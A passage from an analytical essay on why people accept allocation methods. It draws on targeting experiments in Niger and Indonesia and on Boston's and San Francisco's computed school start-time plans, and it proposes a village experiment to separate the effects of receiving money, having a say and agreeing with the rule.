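Premand and Schnitzer (2018), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, ran a similar experiment in 318 villages in Niger. Much more was at stake, because recipients got about $20 a month for two years. The experiment used three methods: a proxy means test, a formula for identifying households at risk of hunger, and the average ranking from three village committees of five people each.

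The proxy means test was best at finding households with low consumption. The households it selected consumed 15% less than those the committees selected. On other measures, such as assets, income and child malnutrition, the methods did about equally well.

Three to five months after payments began, the researchers interviewed people in about half of the villages. Nearly 90% were satisfied or very satisfied, with no significant difference between methods. People were slightly more willing to see a formula used again than the committees. This preference came from those who had received nothing. They were 7 percentage points more likely to want the proxy means test again, and 11 points more likely to want the hunger formula again, than similar people were to want the committees again.

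Officials can easily overestimate acceptance, as an earlier step in the programme shows. After each selection, officials presented the list to the village for approval, and villages confirmed more than 99% of the households. According to the researchers, field reports suggest that people tended not to object in public. In the later interviews, 55.5% said that at least one poor household had been left out. They may not have been criticising the method, since the programme could afford to cover only about half of the poor.

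In both countries, people ranked other households by how poor they were, but nobody asked them which rule they wanted, for example whether widows should come before large families. The experiments can therefore show which methods people accepted, but not whether that was because the methods matched their priorities.

### School timetables in Boston and San Francisco

Boston's plan to change school start times failed even though officials had asked for people's views first. The city wanted teenagers to start later because research suggests they learn better that way. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reported that the plan drew on 18 months of feedback from 10,000 students, relatives and staff. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) computed a timetable for the whole city because schools share buses, which makes it hard to change one school's hours without changing others.

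The result would have changed the start times of 84% of the city's 125 public schools, according to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). Many young children would have started earlier. A statement published by the teachers' union, *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students*, objected to shifts of up to two hours, to four-year-olds starting at 7:15, and to officials who "resorted to an MIT algorithm". On 22 December 2017, the Associated Press (2017) reported that the superintendent had dropped the plan.

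There is little sign that the consultation mismeasured people's values. The district's survey had found parents with opposing preferences within every school, so officials knew that no timetable would please everyone. The superintendent also did not conclude that families rejected the goal. In the statement quoted in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback*, he said that the new schedule would have supported students' academic success, but that the shifts disrupted family life more than the district had intended.

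More likely, the plan gave too little weight to the burden on individual families. A parent who spoke to the same broadcaster for *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times* said it would have been hard to find a job that fitted around the new pickup time. The burden on a family like hers depends on how far the new time is from the one they have arranged work and childcare around. A question about the best time to start school doesn't measure this, even if everybody answers honestly. Lee and colleagues also blame the failure on developers who tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked important constraints on families.

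The timing of the survey probably mattered too, because the district ran it the year before it published the new times. A parent could sincerely want teenagers to sleep longer without knowing that this would mean a 7:15 start for her own six-year-old. Officials could have shown each family two or three possible timetables, with the times for their children's schools, and asked which they could accept. We can't tell from the protests how many families would have refused.

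Opposition to algorithms in general doesn't explain the failure well. UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules* reports that an algorithm for planning Boston's bus routes took 50 buses off the road in the same year. Arthur Delarue, who helped design that algorithm as a student at MIT, later worked on new start times for San Francisco's 133 public schools. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* reports that a majority approved of the San Francisco changes in a survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff. This suggests that families can accept a computed timetable. The comparison can't show why the responses differed, because the cities, schedules and consultations were all different. Majority approval also doesn't rule out a timetable being very hard on a few families.

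### Why people accept an allocation

People might accept an allocation because they got something, the procedure seemed fair, they had a say in the design, or they agreed with the rule.

Receiving money clearly affected whether people approved of the method. In Niger, 94% of recipients wanted the same method used again, compared with 71% of people who had received nothing. The two groups differed in other ways, since recipients were supposed to be poorer, and some recipients may have hesitated to criticise a programme that was paying them. But the 23-point gap is at least twice as large as any difference between methods. A method's approval rating therefore also depends on how many people receive money. With 43% of households receiving it, these answers imply that 81% of people would want the method again. If only 10% received money and each group's answers stayed the same, the figure would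 be 73%.

This can't explain the Indonesian result, however, because the government fixed the number of recipients in advance and the same share of households got money under each method.

Having a say is a more plausible explanation there, but people didn't need to take part personally. In half of the villages where residents did the ranking, only a few local leaders could attend. This reduced attendance from 48% of households to 18%, but satisfaction was no lower. In the villages that combined both methods, residents ranked everybody but the formula determined the final list. Households there complained less than those in villages that used the formula alone, but they were not significantly more satisfied. Perhaps a say in the process satisfies people only if it decides the outcome, or perhaps these households agreed less with the final list.

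Alatas and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. If people were happier because residents produced a different list, satisfaction should have risen less in villages where the residents' list resembled the formula's. The researchers found no such pattern and infer that knowing a local process had taken place made people more satisfied. They don't rule out that the list itself also mattered, since people wanted fewer changes to the residents' lists.

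Comparing the two countries suggests that people mainly judge an allocation method by who ends up on the list, though two countries are far too few to settle the matter. In Indonesia, the residents' list matched people's private views of who was poor much better than the formula's list did, and people preferred it. In Niger, the committees' choices and the proxy means test matched local views about equally well. Neighbours considered 62% of the households chosen by the committees to be poor, compared with 59% of those chosen by the test, and people were equally satisfied with both methods.

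Trust in the procedure could produce the same pattern, because people who suspect their neighbours of cheating may see a formula as fairer, even if they had no part in designing it. In Niger, 48% of respondents thought committee members might try to benefit themselves. Two of the three committees did favour their own members' households over others with similar living standards, by 14 and 20 percentage points. Averaging the three rankings cut this advantage to about 8 points. In Indonesia, by contrast, leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money when residents did the ranking than when officials used the formula.

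### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running a larger version of the village experiments. They would first ask households in every village to choose between pairs of invented households, then estimate each village's priorities from their choices. Everyone would have to answer these questions, including people whose answers would not be used, because being asked may itself feel like having a say.

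The next step is to form groups of three villages with similar priorities and randomly give each village a different treatment:

- One village settles the weights for its own formula at a public meeting.
- Another gets exactly the same weights from officials, without a meeting.
- The last gets weights from officials that reflect the priorities of a very different village.

The first two villages follow the same rule, so a difference in acceptance between them would come from having a say. The last two have no say, so a difference between them would come from agreement with the rule. To measure the effect of a favourable result, researchers could draw lots among households near the cut-off in every village and compare winners with losers. In a random half of the groups, they could also let people check their records and appeal, which would test one part of a fair procedure.

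Researchers should ask people whether they approve of the rule before they know their own result, and again a few months later. If approval falls sharply among those who lost out, their first answers were a poor predictor of acceptance, as they may have been in Boston. Interviews alone would not be enough, because villages in Niger readily approved the lists in public. Researchers should also track complaints and appeals and hold a secret vote on whether to keep the rule, since these are less likely to reflect mere politeness.

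Such an experiment would have to be large. If agreeing with the rule has only a third as much effect as receiving the money, detecting that effect takes roughly nine times as many people. Randomising whole villages raises the number further, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.
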